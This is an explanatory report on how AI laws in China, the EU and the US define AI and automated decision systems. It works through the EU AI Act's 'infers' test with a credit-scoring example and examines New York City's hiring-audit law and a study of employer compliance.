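# How legal definitions of AI decide which systems regulators reach: China, the European Union and the United States

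## What a definition does in an AI law

A legal definition sets what a word means in a particular law. In the laws on artificial intelligence (AI) that governments have written since 2018, definitions determine which computer systems and companies a regulator can reach. A firm whose product meets the definition may have to test it, keep records on it, register it with an agency or withdraw it from sale. Otherwise, the firm has no duties under that law, however much harm the product does.

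Artificial intelligence is hard to define in law because the term has never referred to one kind of machine. Engineers have applied it to programs that play games, predict protein structures, diagnose eye disease and write essays, and they tend to stop using it once a technique becomes ordinary. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides the scope of any AI law into four parts: what it regulates, whom, where, and from when. The definition of AI affects what the law regulates. Definitions of other terms, such as "developer" or "provider", affect whom it regulates and can matter just as much.

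### Three legal settings

China has no single AI law. The government relies on the general Cybersecurity Law and a series of narrower instruments, many of them departmental rules, which ministries and agencies issue. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet authority (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). Companies must register a service with the authorities before launch if regulators think it can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Each rule tends to cover one type of online service and have its own definition, so the CAC can issue a new rule for a new product without changing the old ones. Rules on AI companions, for instance, took effect in July 2026.

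The European Union put most of its AI rules into one text, the AI Act, which entered into force in 2024. As an EU regulation, the Act binds companies in every member state directly, without national laws to carry it out, so one set of definitions serves the whole bloc. The European Commission's AI Office shares enforcement with national authorities. The Act sorts systems by risk, banning the riskiest and placing few or no duties on the least risky. The main duties for the "high-risk" class in between now start in late 2027, after European companies won a delay.

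In the United States, the states have moved first on AI regulation. Bills have been introduced in Congress, but it has passed no general AI law and, according to eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), has repeatedly refused to override state AI laws despite pressure from President Trump. Colorado enacted a broad statute on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one on "automated decision-making technology". Statutory wording matters especially in the United States because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026), in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook from the policy group Aspen Digital, conclude that legislators now have to get definitions right in the text itself. That slightly overstates the point, since Congress can still expressly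 give an agency the power to define a term.

### Models, systems and agents

A model is the part of an AI system that developers train, by running data through a program that adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good enough. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, and several laws use it to measure a model's size. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, which is the arrangement in which the computer combines them. It proposes defining a system as the model plus everything else a working product needs, including at least an interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. In early 2023, for example, people typed into ChatGPT, a system that used the model GPT-3.5.

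An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps. It plans, uses tools such as a web browser or a payment service, acts on its surroundings and adjusts to the results. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that when a firm builds an agent on another company's model, the regulator has to deal with both the model and the agent, and often with two companies that have different duties.

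Courts have already had to decide whether a fault lies with an AI model or with the system built around it. In a Chinese case about the companion app AlienChat, the court convicted the app's developers of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them and not with the underlying model, because the parts they had added had led the model to produce the material. Lawmakers have defined AI systems more often than AI models. In their review, Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Many of the model definitions describe a model only by its place in a system.

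### How a law's reach is built

A law's definition of AI is usually only one of several scope conditions that must all be met before any duty applies. An invented case shows how these conditions combine.

Suppose a hardware shop uses a chatbot on its website to answer questions and to grant or refuse refunds. One company trained the language model, and a software firm built the chatbot around it. Suppose too that a legislature has passed this law: "A business with more than fifty employees that uses a conversational program to decide customers' claims, and makes the program available to the public, must offer an appeal to a human being. Programs on trial are exempt."

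- **What the thing is.** The law covers conversational programs, so the chatbot qualifies. A web form that refuses refunds by a fixed rule would do customers the same wrong, and the law would miss it.
- **Who supplies or uses it.** The duty falls on the business that uses the program. The software firm owes nothing, though it may be the only party able to correct a fault.
- **What it is used for.** The chatbot decides claims. If the shop restricted it to opening hours and stock levels, the duty would vanish.
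- **How large it is.** A shop with forty employees could run identical software free of the law. Legislators can also measure the model, or the number of users.
- **How it is offered.** Customers reach the chatbot themselves. If only the staff behind the counter could consult it, the same program would make the same decisions outside the law.
- **What is exempt.** The shop could call the first year a trial, and the imaginary law sets no limit on how long a trial may last.

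A company that wants to avoid the duty needs to fail only one condition, and it will pick the easiest, which here is probably the word "trial". Even if the legislature described a conversational program perfectly, a company could still use the exemption to avoid the duty. Cavello and colleagues find that companion terms in real statutes often decide whom a law covers.

The conditions can be applied in any order with the same result, and each can only exclude cases. A later condition can exclude systems that an overly broad definition covers, but no later condition in the same series can bring back a system that the definition left out.

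Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. A definition can be both. For example, a law meant to prevent accidents might define AI as any machine able to achieve goals in the world. This would cover a program that wins at board games, which endangers nobody. Read literally, it would not cover a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car fails at its goal. Schuett uses both examples, taking the car from an earlier legal scholar, Matthew Scherer.

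### Four ways to define

Drafters can define AI by technique (how engineers make it), capability (what it can do), use (what people do with it) or size. Schuett's paper sets out the first three. Size came into AI law later, with very large models. Cavello and colleagues trace nearly all the legal definitions now in circulation to four families, each with a founding text. These families match the four methods only roughly.

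| Family | Founding text | Words that select | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | US defence authorisation act, 2018 | Five alternatives, among them systems for tasks "requiring human-like perception" and "a set of techniques, including machine learning" | Capability and technique, mixed |
| AI system | Recommendation of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, 2019 (not binding) | A "machine-based system" that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | Capability |
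| Automated decision system | Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019 that never passed | A "computational process" that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" affecting consumers | Use |
| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act, 2024 | A model "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" | Capability, with size as a stand-in |

Whether a definition is too broad depends on the legal consequences attached to it. The Pentagon needed the defence definition as a common vocabulary for budgets, purchasing and a new senior post, not for regulation, and a broad definition does little harm for those purposes. Mark Dalton, who wrote the entry on it for Cavello and colleagues, argues that the wording could cover basic statistical models and conventional automation, and that problems began when drafters borrowed it for rules that needed more precision.

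In November 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the OECD revised its text to define an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. The EU's basic definition is similar. Margaret Mitchell, a machine-learning researcher writing in the same handbook, objects that traditional weather forecasting fits the new wording, since it takes in sensor readings, applies the equations of physics and produces predictions that change what farmers do. Older rule-based programs, such as the early chatbot ELIZA, may not fit it, since they follow instructions that someone wrote in advance.

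Definitions based on a system's use avoid that argument because they do not depend on how the system works internally. The automated-decision definitions did not need to change when generative AI arrived. Critics object instead that they would cover a spreadsheet. B Cavello argues that a spreadsheet should be covered if an organisation uses it to make consequential decisions about people. A 2022 version of the bill limits its scope through other terms, applying only to "critical decisions" in fields such as housing, credit and employment, and only to companies above a certain size. Its weak point is the word "decision", which it does not define.

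Size became a criterion in AI law through general-purpose models. The EU had drafted its Act around each system's intended purpose, but ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, appeared during negotiations. Legislators added a category for models that can do many things. To single out the strongest, they used training compute as a proxy for capability because nobody had a reliable test of it. California's law on frontier models, meaning the most heavily trained ones, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and also considers annual revenue when defining "large" developers.

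*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) also includes definitions based on the type of output, such as synthetic images, and cases in which a public authority designates a system. Designation does not have to depend on a definition of AI. In August 2026 the EU used its online content law, which identifies the largest platforms and search engines by their number of users, to add ChatGPT to its list of digital services under closer scrutiny.

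### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett derives six requirements for legal definitions from constitutional principles and good drafting practice. A definition must not be over-inclusive, because EU law forbids measures that go further than their aim requires. It must not be under-inclusive, or the law will not achieve that aim. It must be precise and understandable, since people are entitled to know their obligations; the US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. It should be practicable, so that a court can apply it with little effort and the information it usually has. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

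Schuett finds that existing definitions of AI clearly meet only one of these six requirements, flexibility. They are over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and it is debatable whether they are understandable and practicable. Many are imprecise because they compare machines with human intelligence, which has no agreed definition either. Others replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is no more precise. Schuett also argues that no definition of AI could meet all six requirements, because the term covers systems with very different risks and any wording faithful to it will include harmless ones.

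One reply is that courts handle vague words all the time. Schuett answers that vagueness comes in degrees, that "AI" is an extremely vague term, and that leaving the word to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Another reply is that Schuett, who admits the grades are subjective, grades the definition as though it alone set the law's reach. The failings are not equally serious when a law has several scope conditions. Later conditions can exclude the board-game programs, but they cannot bring back a system the definition missed. They also do not help a company that cannot tell whether a vague term covers its system, because it still has to work out whether the rest of the law concerns it.

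Schuett proposes that laws drop the term "AI" and instead name the sources of risk, combining several elements. An example is a law on facial recognition for law enforcement based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This is more precise, but each added element narrows the law's reach. The example would not cover police facial recognition software trained by another method.

Readers disagreed about how much the definition of AI mattered in the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021. The definition was a single sentence, which Schuett, in a revised version of the paper, calls an "empty shell" because the real limits lay in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites two analyses that took the sentence seriously and found it too broad. The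 final Act kept the list of uses but dropped the list of techniques, so it relies mostly on the word "infers" to separate AI from ordinary software.

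## "AI system": the EU test of inference

Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines. General-purpose models have separate rules. A bank or hospital that wants to know whether the Act covers its software has to start with that definition. It requires that a system "infers", and lawyers still disagree about which programs do.

### From a list to a verb

The Commission's draft of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that its makers had developed with "one or more of the techniques and approaches" in an annex. The software also had to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set. The annex had three entries:

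- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which apply rules that engineers have collected from specialists;
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

The statistical entry drew the sharpest criticism. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2021) presents evidence that Patrick Glauner, who teaches AI at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, gave to German and French parliamentary committees. He pointed out that computing a mean is a statistical procedure, so the draft classed any program that does it as AI, along with almost all other software. The draft was also too narrow in one respect, because it covered only "software" and so would have excluded AI implemented purely in hardware.

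Think tanks objected on economic grounds. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021), in *Report on the definition of 'AI' in the EU AI Regulation*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, called the definition so sweeping that it would impose significant costs on a broad range of software. Grady (2023), in *The AI Act should be technology neutral*, wanted a definition limited to the specific approaches that create new problems. But Glauner's fear that every company would face unforeseeable risks was overdone, because the heavy duties also depended on the annex of high-risk uses, and averaging rainfall figures was not among them.

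In a March 2022 WIRED essay, *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued against narrowing the draft's definition of AI. Some participants wanted to limit the term to "complex" machine learning, or to reasoning ordinarily called intelligent. According to the Hertie School's summary, *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she thought this could leave systems without oversight and preferred a simple, broad definition.

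The replacement wording came from the OECD. Its 2019 definition resembled the Commission's draft but had no list of techniques. It described a system producing predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD added "infers", replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and added "content" to the outputs. The last two changes suited products like ChatGPT, which write text and pursue goals that nobody has spelled out in code. EU negotiators adopted almost all of the 2023 wording.

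Part of the old annex moved into recital 12. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles and guide interpretation but are not binding. Recital 12 describes the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems and lists two groups of techniques that enable it: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It omits the annex's statistical entry. The recital also distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software" and excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

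### Seven elements, one test

Article 96 of the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidance on the definition. The Commission approved a text on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted it on 29 July. Its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) breaks Article 3(1) into seven elements. The left-hand column below gives the definition in order, without its connecting words.

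| Words of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | What the element excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Anything that runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Produces outputs that no person controls by hand or specifies exactly | Tools that people operate entirely by hand |
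| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Optional, because of "may" | Nothing |
| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals in the code, or goals that an observer could deduce from behaviour | Hardly anything |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The builders used machine learning or a logic- or knowledge-based approach | Traditional software and several named exceptions |
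| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories of output | Hardly anything |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Includes effects on data flows and other software | Passive systems |

A system can meet the autonomy condition even if a person types in every input, provided that it works out the output by itself. The Commission concedes that ordinary software has generated predictions for decades and can make recommendations too. Almost any business program therefore meets six of the seven elements, so whether it counts as an AI system depends on whether it "infers".

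The Commission says that "infers how to generate outputs" refers mainly to the building phase, when developers use a technique that lets the system work out how to produce its answers. In ordinary technical usage, inference is what a finished model does when it receives an input and returns an answer. On the Commission's reading, a fraud detector that learned its patterns two years ago and has not changed since still counts as AI, because it learned while its developers were building it. The elements of the definition do not all have to be present in both the building and use phases.

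### What counts as inferring

The Commission lists qualifying techniques in paragraphs 32 to 39. Machine learning includes supervised learning, as in a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". It also includes unsupervised learning, such as grouping chemical compounds to find new drugs, and reinforcement learning, such as a robot arm learning to grasp objects by trial and error. Logic- and knowledge-based approaches include early expert systems for medical diagnosis and "search and optimisation methods", a phrase that also appeared in the 2021 annex, in the statistical entry that was later deleted.

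Paragraphs 42 to 51 then describe four groups of systems that fall outside the definition, even though some of them can "infer in a narrow manner":

- **Systems for improving mathematical optimisation.** The Commission mentions linear and logistic regression here, two standard statistical methods. Its worked examples are machine learning that speeds up the physics calculations in weather forecasting, and a satellite network that predicts traffic in order to share out bandwidth.
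- **Basic data processing.** Examples are a database query for last month's customers, an ordinary spreadsheet and a sales dashboard that displays trends without recommending anything.
- **Classical heuristics.** These are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The example is a chess program that uses minimax. It looks ahead through the possible moves, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that hurts it most, and scores the resulting positions with a formula.
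- **Simple prediction systems.** A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is outside, and so is one that predicts a shop's daily sales from a mean.

The exclusion of averages rules out Glauner's example. The weather example partly answers Margaret Mitchell's objection that traditional forecasting fits the OECD wording, though the Commission excludes such forecasting by making an exception rather than by relying on the meaning of "infers".

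Several of these exclusions are hard to reconcile with the list of qualifying techniques. Minimax is a search method, and search methods are on that list. The Commission excludes the chess program because it assesses positions without learning from data, but expert systems, which qualify, do not learn from data either. The Act does not need to cover a chess program, but a hospital could use the same type of heuristics to rank emergency patients, which is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

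The recital appears to both exclude and include expert systems. It excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined, and people write the rules of an expert system, but it includes systems that infer "from encoded knowledge". The two can be reconciled if the exclusion covers only programs that carry out each rule as written, such as payroll software. An expert system has an engine that combines hundreds of rules and can reach a conclusion that no one wrote down. Article 10 of the Act supports this reading. Even after its 2026 revision, it has a provision for high-risk AI systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models", which would be pointless if every AI system had to learn from data.

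The Commission does not draw that distinction clearly. Paragraph 55 refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the diagnostic ones the Commission has just included. Lawyers interpret the text differently. *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, lists rule-based expert systems among those the Commission excludes. According to another legal blog, Data Protection Report, the same text may include them.

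The Commission's general reason for the exclusions is also awkward. In paragraph 41 it says that the excluded systems have limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output", but in paragraph 23 it says that a system need not adapt after deployment to be AI. A large neural network whose parameters no longer change does not adjust itself either, yet it is clearly AI.

### Two credit scores

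The definition matters in lending because the Act lists evaluating people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. A hypothetical lender has ten years of records showing which borrowers repaid. It refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is 20 per cent or more, and it builds two models to estimate that chance.

The first model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training consists of finding the weights that best fit the past loans. Suppose that this gives:

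z = −3.0 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 2.0 × (share of credit limit in use)

An applicant with one missed payment who is using 60 per cent of the limit gets z = −3.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 = −1.0. The formula turns that into a 27 per cent chance of default, and the lender refuses the loan.

The other model uses boosted trees. A tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The training program fits one tree, fits another to correct the first one's errors, and repeats this, often hundreds of times. The numbers add up to z, and the same formula converts z into a probability. With only two trees, the same applicant's score might start at −1.9, rise by 0.6 for a missed payment, and rise by another 0.25 for combining a missed payment with use of more than half the limit. That makes z = −1.05 and the chance of default 26 per cent, so the lender refuses again.

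Suppose the two models are almost equally accurate across all the old loans. They learned from the same labelled examples, serve the same purpose and refuse nearly the same people. The main technical difference is that trees can pick up combinations of facts, while a plain regression gives each fact a fixed weight regardless of the others.

Whether each score comes from an "AI system" depends on the passage that a lawyer relies on.

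| Passage | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) and recital 12: learns from data | AI | AI |
| Paragraph 33: supervised learning | AI | AI |
| Paragraph 42, if it excludes regression in general | Not AI | AI |
| Paragraph 42, if it excludes regression only as an aid to computation | AI | AI |
| Paragraph 49: a "basic statistical learning rule" would do as well | Arguably not AI | Arguably not AI |

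Paragraph 42 is ambiguously worded. It excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that "accelerate and approximate" established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean regression itself, or only tools that make such calculations faster. The Commission also loosely calls regression an optimisation method, but regression is a statistical model whose weights a computer finds through optimisation.

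In *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the guidance excluded systems based on logistic regression, as the financial sector and especially banks had asked. Data Protection Report thought the exclusion could take many scoring and insurance systems out of the high-risk category. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) read the same paragraph as leaving some of these systems inside the Act. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), it relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve computing performance with adjustments to a system's "decision making models". The ICCL argues that a regression that decides who receives a benefit or a loan involves the second kind, so the Act still covers it.

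The ICCL has the stronger argument. All the Commission's examples in that group concern faster or more efficient computation, not judgements about people. Recital 12 also describes credit scoring by regression almost exactly, since the system derives a model from data. But a bank that prefers the lenient reading can point to the words "logistic regression" in an official document.

Paragraph 49 excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system uses machine learning. If logistic regression counts as such a rule, the lender's boosted trees are excluded too, because they barely improve on it, though a more accurate set of trees would be covered. A court would probably not go that far, because the Commission's examples in this passage are all simple averages, but the Commission has not set a limit on what counts as "basic".

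### The critics and the Commission's reply

The ICCL and Technology's Legal Edge both object that the line between AI and other software does not reflect any meaningful difference. Technology's Legal Edge argues that it is arbitrary to exclude a simple statistical model but include a neural network that does nearly the same computation. The ICCL adds that the Commission contradicts recital 12, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", any one of which should be enough. The Commission accepts that the excluded models can infer, but says that they do not go beyond basic data processing.

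The Commission suggests that long use can indicate that a system is basic, reasoning that the ICCL calls bizarre. Data Protection Report offers a possible rationale, which is that the Act aims at new technologies whose risks people do not yet understand. That makes some sense for a novel medical device but little for lending, where a refusal hurts the applicant just as much if the method is fifty years old. Boosted trees have also been around since the late 1990s. The Commission could have better justified treating the two scores differently by pointing out that anyone can read a regression's weights and see what each fact contributed, which is much harder with hundreds of trees.

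Criticism led to few changes in the text. The ICCL published its objections the day after the February version was approved, and the version the Commission adopted in July still contains the sentences the ICCL had quoted and criticized.

Bryson's essay predates the guidelines by three years, but one of its warnings applies to them. According to the Hertie School's summary, Bryson also thought that a definition could be too broad, and that this might push companies and governments towards "the second-best system". An exemption for regression narrows the definition but would create the same incentive, because a lender could choose a less accurate method to reduce its paperwork. Even so, Bryson (2025), in *From Definition to Regulation*, calls the Act a rock-solid piece of legislation.

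At the end of its guidelines, the Commission responds to worries about the definition's breadth by pointing out that the Act regulates only some AI systems. The Act bans some, imposes duties on those it classes as high-risk, and sets transparency requirements for a few others, such as chatbots. The Commission says the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements.

That is not quite accurate, because Article 4 of the Act applies to providers and deployers of AI systems whatever the risk. It concerns AI literacy, meaning that staff understand the systems they work with. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, softened this duty. Companies must now "take measures to support" literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. The burden is light for a firm with a harmless AI system, so the Commission's main point still holds.

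It does not help with systems that the definition leaves out. For the hypothetical lender, the generous reading of paragraph 42 would remove the duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Other laws would still apply, including data protection rules on decisions based on credit scores.

Data Protection Report advises companies to check first whether their tool does something that the Act bans or lists as high-risk, and only then to consider whether it is an AI system. For banned practices, the blog doubts that the definition is worth arguing over, since fines reach 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover and the practice is probably risky under other laws anyway. For high-risk uses, the maximum is 3 per cent and the argument is worth making. Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's note on the guidelines, finds that they muddy an already opaque definition, but it also questions whether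 this matters in practice. It matters most to firms that use old statistical methods in tools on the high-risk list, including much of banking and insurance.

Some of those firms also have a temporary exemption. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date are exempt from the high-risk duties until their makers change them significantly, though the rules are stricter for public authorities. The Commission's guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, when those duties were due to begin. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties. It did not change Article 3(1), although it rewrote the definition of "safety component" later in the same article.

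### The US federal definitions

Congress has defined AI in two statutes, and other federal texts borrow those definitions. The defence authorisation act of 2018 lists five alternatives, and a system has to meet only one. They include any system that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets", and any that solves tasks requiring human-like planning.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which organises federal research, follows the OECD's 2019 wording instead and adds that the system perceives an environment, uses automated analysis to "abstract such perceptions into models", and uses "model inference" to formulate options. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and President Trump's order of January 2025 both adopted this definition.

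The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a research institute in Washington, distinguishes definitions that compare machines with people from definitions that name specific technical abilities. Definitions based on human comparisons adapt easily to new technology because they cover any new machine that does a human task, however it works. The 2018 text relies on such comparisons, while the 2020 text and the EU's definition name technical abilities.

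Neither American text has an equivalent of recital 12 or the Commission's exclusions. Both of the hypothetical lender's scores fall within the 2018 definition, because the models behind them learned from data. They also fit the 2020 definition, because they are predictions from models that a computer built automatically. The minimax chess program fits the 2018 text too, because chess requires planning.

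This breadth has little practical effect, since a lender whose model meets either definition takes on no duty to test it or explain a refusal. The 2020 definition is dated in one respect, which is that it does not mention "content". A program that writes an essay is therefore covered only if it counts as making a prediction, recommendation or decision. A language model arguably does, because it predicts one piece of text after another.

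### No ruling yet

The guidelines are not binding, as the Commission states. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of Article 3(1), and it does not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

The first reference to the Court of Justice about the AI Act came from Bulgaria, where the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was an automated decision system under the Act, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In November 2024 the Sofia District Court sent the Court of Justice 17 questions.

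The questions in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, do not concern the definition of an AI system. Those about the Act mostly concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Others concern consumer law, such as whether a company may charge compensation at the full monthly rate when the customer had a promotional one. The several references to "Article 3(1)" in the questions are to two consumer directives, not to the Act's definition.

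The Court could still interpret the definition indirectly. Article 86 applies only to AI systems, and the Bulgarian judge's wording does not clearly separate "artificial intelligence" from "automated decisions". If Yettel's software multiplies usage by a tariff and adds fees from the contract, it follows rules that people wrote, and recital 12 strongly suggests that it is not AI. The Court might say so, or it might equally answer that billing is not a high-risk use, or that Article 86 did not yet apply, without interpreting "infers".

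Another case from the same Bulgarian court, a dispute between two insurers, gives the Court a slightly better chance to clarify the definition. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, explains that an expert witness used software to prepare a report for the judge. The referring court asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". A full answer would have to explain why producing an automated outcome is not enough to make a program AI. The Court can avoid that question too, because the relevant high-risk category covers systems used by or for judicial authorities, and on a literal reading an expert witness is not a judicial authority.

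Smith (2026), writing in May in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thought that neither reference could succeed on Article 86 for the time being. The Court's first case on generative AI, which reached an advocate general's opinion in November 2026, will not settle the definition either, because it concerns whether chatbots that draw on online news infringe press publishers' rights (Pliauškaitė, *Notes from the IAPP Europe*). Until a suitable case arrives, a national authority that wants to treat a regression-based credit score as AI can do so without contradicting any judgment, and a bank that disagrees can cite paragraph 42.

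## "Automated decision": scoring tools and the human who signs off

Some laws cover any tool that helps to decide something about a person, whatever its method and whether or not it "infers". Under such a law, the hypothetical lender's two credit scores get the same treatment, and the EU guidelines' possible exclusion of simple regression does not matter. The law's application depends instead on how the loan officer who signs the refusal uses the score. The program has in effect made the decision if the officer only ever confirms its score. When the officer weighs the score against other facts, the program has only helped, and legislators have to specify how much help triggers legal duties.

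### The Algorithmic Accountability Acts

The American model for these laws is the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a federal bill that did not pass but started the "automated decision system" family of definitions. It would have required large companies to assess such systems for bias and other faults, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. It covered even a system that only "facilitates human decision making". Ben Winters, a professor who discusses the bill in the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, connects it with scandals of the time, such as Amazon's admission that an algorithm it had built produced discriminatory results. The sponsors wanted to regulate particular decisions, whereas the 2018 defence definition described AI in general. China's rules on the algorithms that dispatch delivery riders also target a particular use.

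"Facilitates" sets no minimum, so to avoid coverage under this bill a company would have to claim that its tool gave the person deciding no help at all. Winters thinks the word lets companies avoid coverage by describing their procedures as less automated than they are, but that objection better fits later laws that add a word of degree, such as "substantially".

The 2022 version of the bill set an even lower threshold, if anything. It covered any system, software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". A score that counts for a tenth of the outcome is still "a basis". The bill excluded only "passive computing infrastructure", such as web hosting and data storage, which has no influence on the result. It also extended the required assessment from the software to the whole procedure in which a company uses it. B Cavello explains this change by arguing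 that automation can speed up a harmful procedure and hide who is responsible for it, even when the software works as designed. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in June 2025, and Congress has not passed it.

### New York City: "substantially assist or replace"

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. The law applies to a computational process that issues a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, if an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The process must derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence".

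An employer who uses such a tool must get an independent audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 per cent of the men who apply and 40 per cent of the women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low one, although the ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

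The statute does not explain "substantially assist". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, supplied a meaning in its 2023 rules. A tool qualifies only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions that came from other factors, including a person's judgement.

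This is a high bar. The statute's list of exempt tools, such as spam filters and calculators, covers only those that do not even "support" a decision, which suggests that the city council intended a lower one. The department also narrowed the technical half of the definition by requiring that a computer, at least in part, pick the inputs and set their weights to improve accuracy. A points system that a personnel manager drew up falls outside the definition. It is arguable whether the definition covers a regression for which an analyst picked the inputs and the computer only calculated the weights.

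The department read the law more broadly on timing. The law covers screening at any stage, even when people make the final offer. But it protects only people who have applied for a specific post, so it does not cover a program that searches a database of CVs and chooses whom to invite to apply.

An employer can stay outside the law by giving a second criterion the same weight as the score. Suppose a company takes the average of the tool's score and a recruiter's rating. The tool gives three applicants 90, 60 and 30, and the recruiter gives them 60, 65 and 70. The averages are 75, 62.5 and 50. The recruiter's top choice comes last because the tool's scores vary more than the recruiter's, even though the two criteria have equal weight on paper. The rules also set no standard for the recruiter, who may spend five seconds on each file and not know how the tool works.

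### What researchers and auditors found

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere, tried to measure how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers chose the employers at random from a list that was mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. They checked the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any errors.

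| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leans towards professional jobs. The figure for notices may be too low, because the students could not see notices that employers email to applicants.

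These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no scoring tool, may use one but have concluded that it does not "substantially assist", or may have an audit it has not made public. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Some told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, but that does not exempt them, because the law also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion.

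The published audits look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the level at which US regulators usually begin to suspect discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to withhold a bad result, because the city fines them at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination suit.

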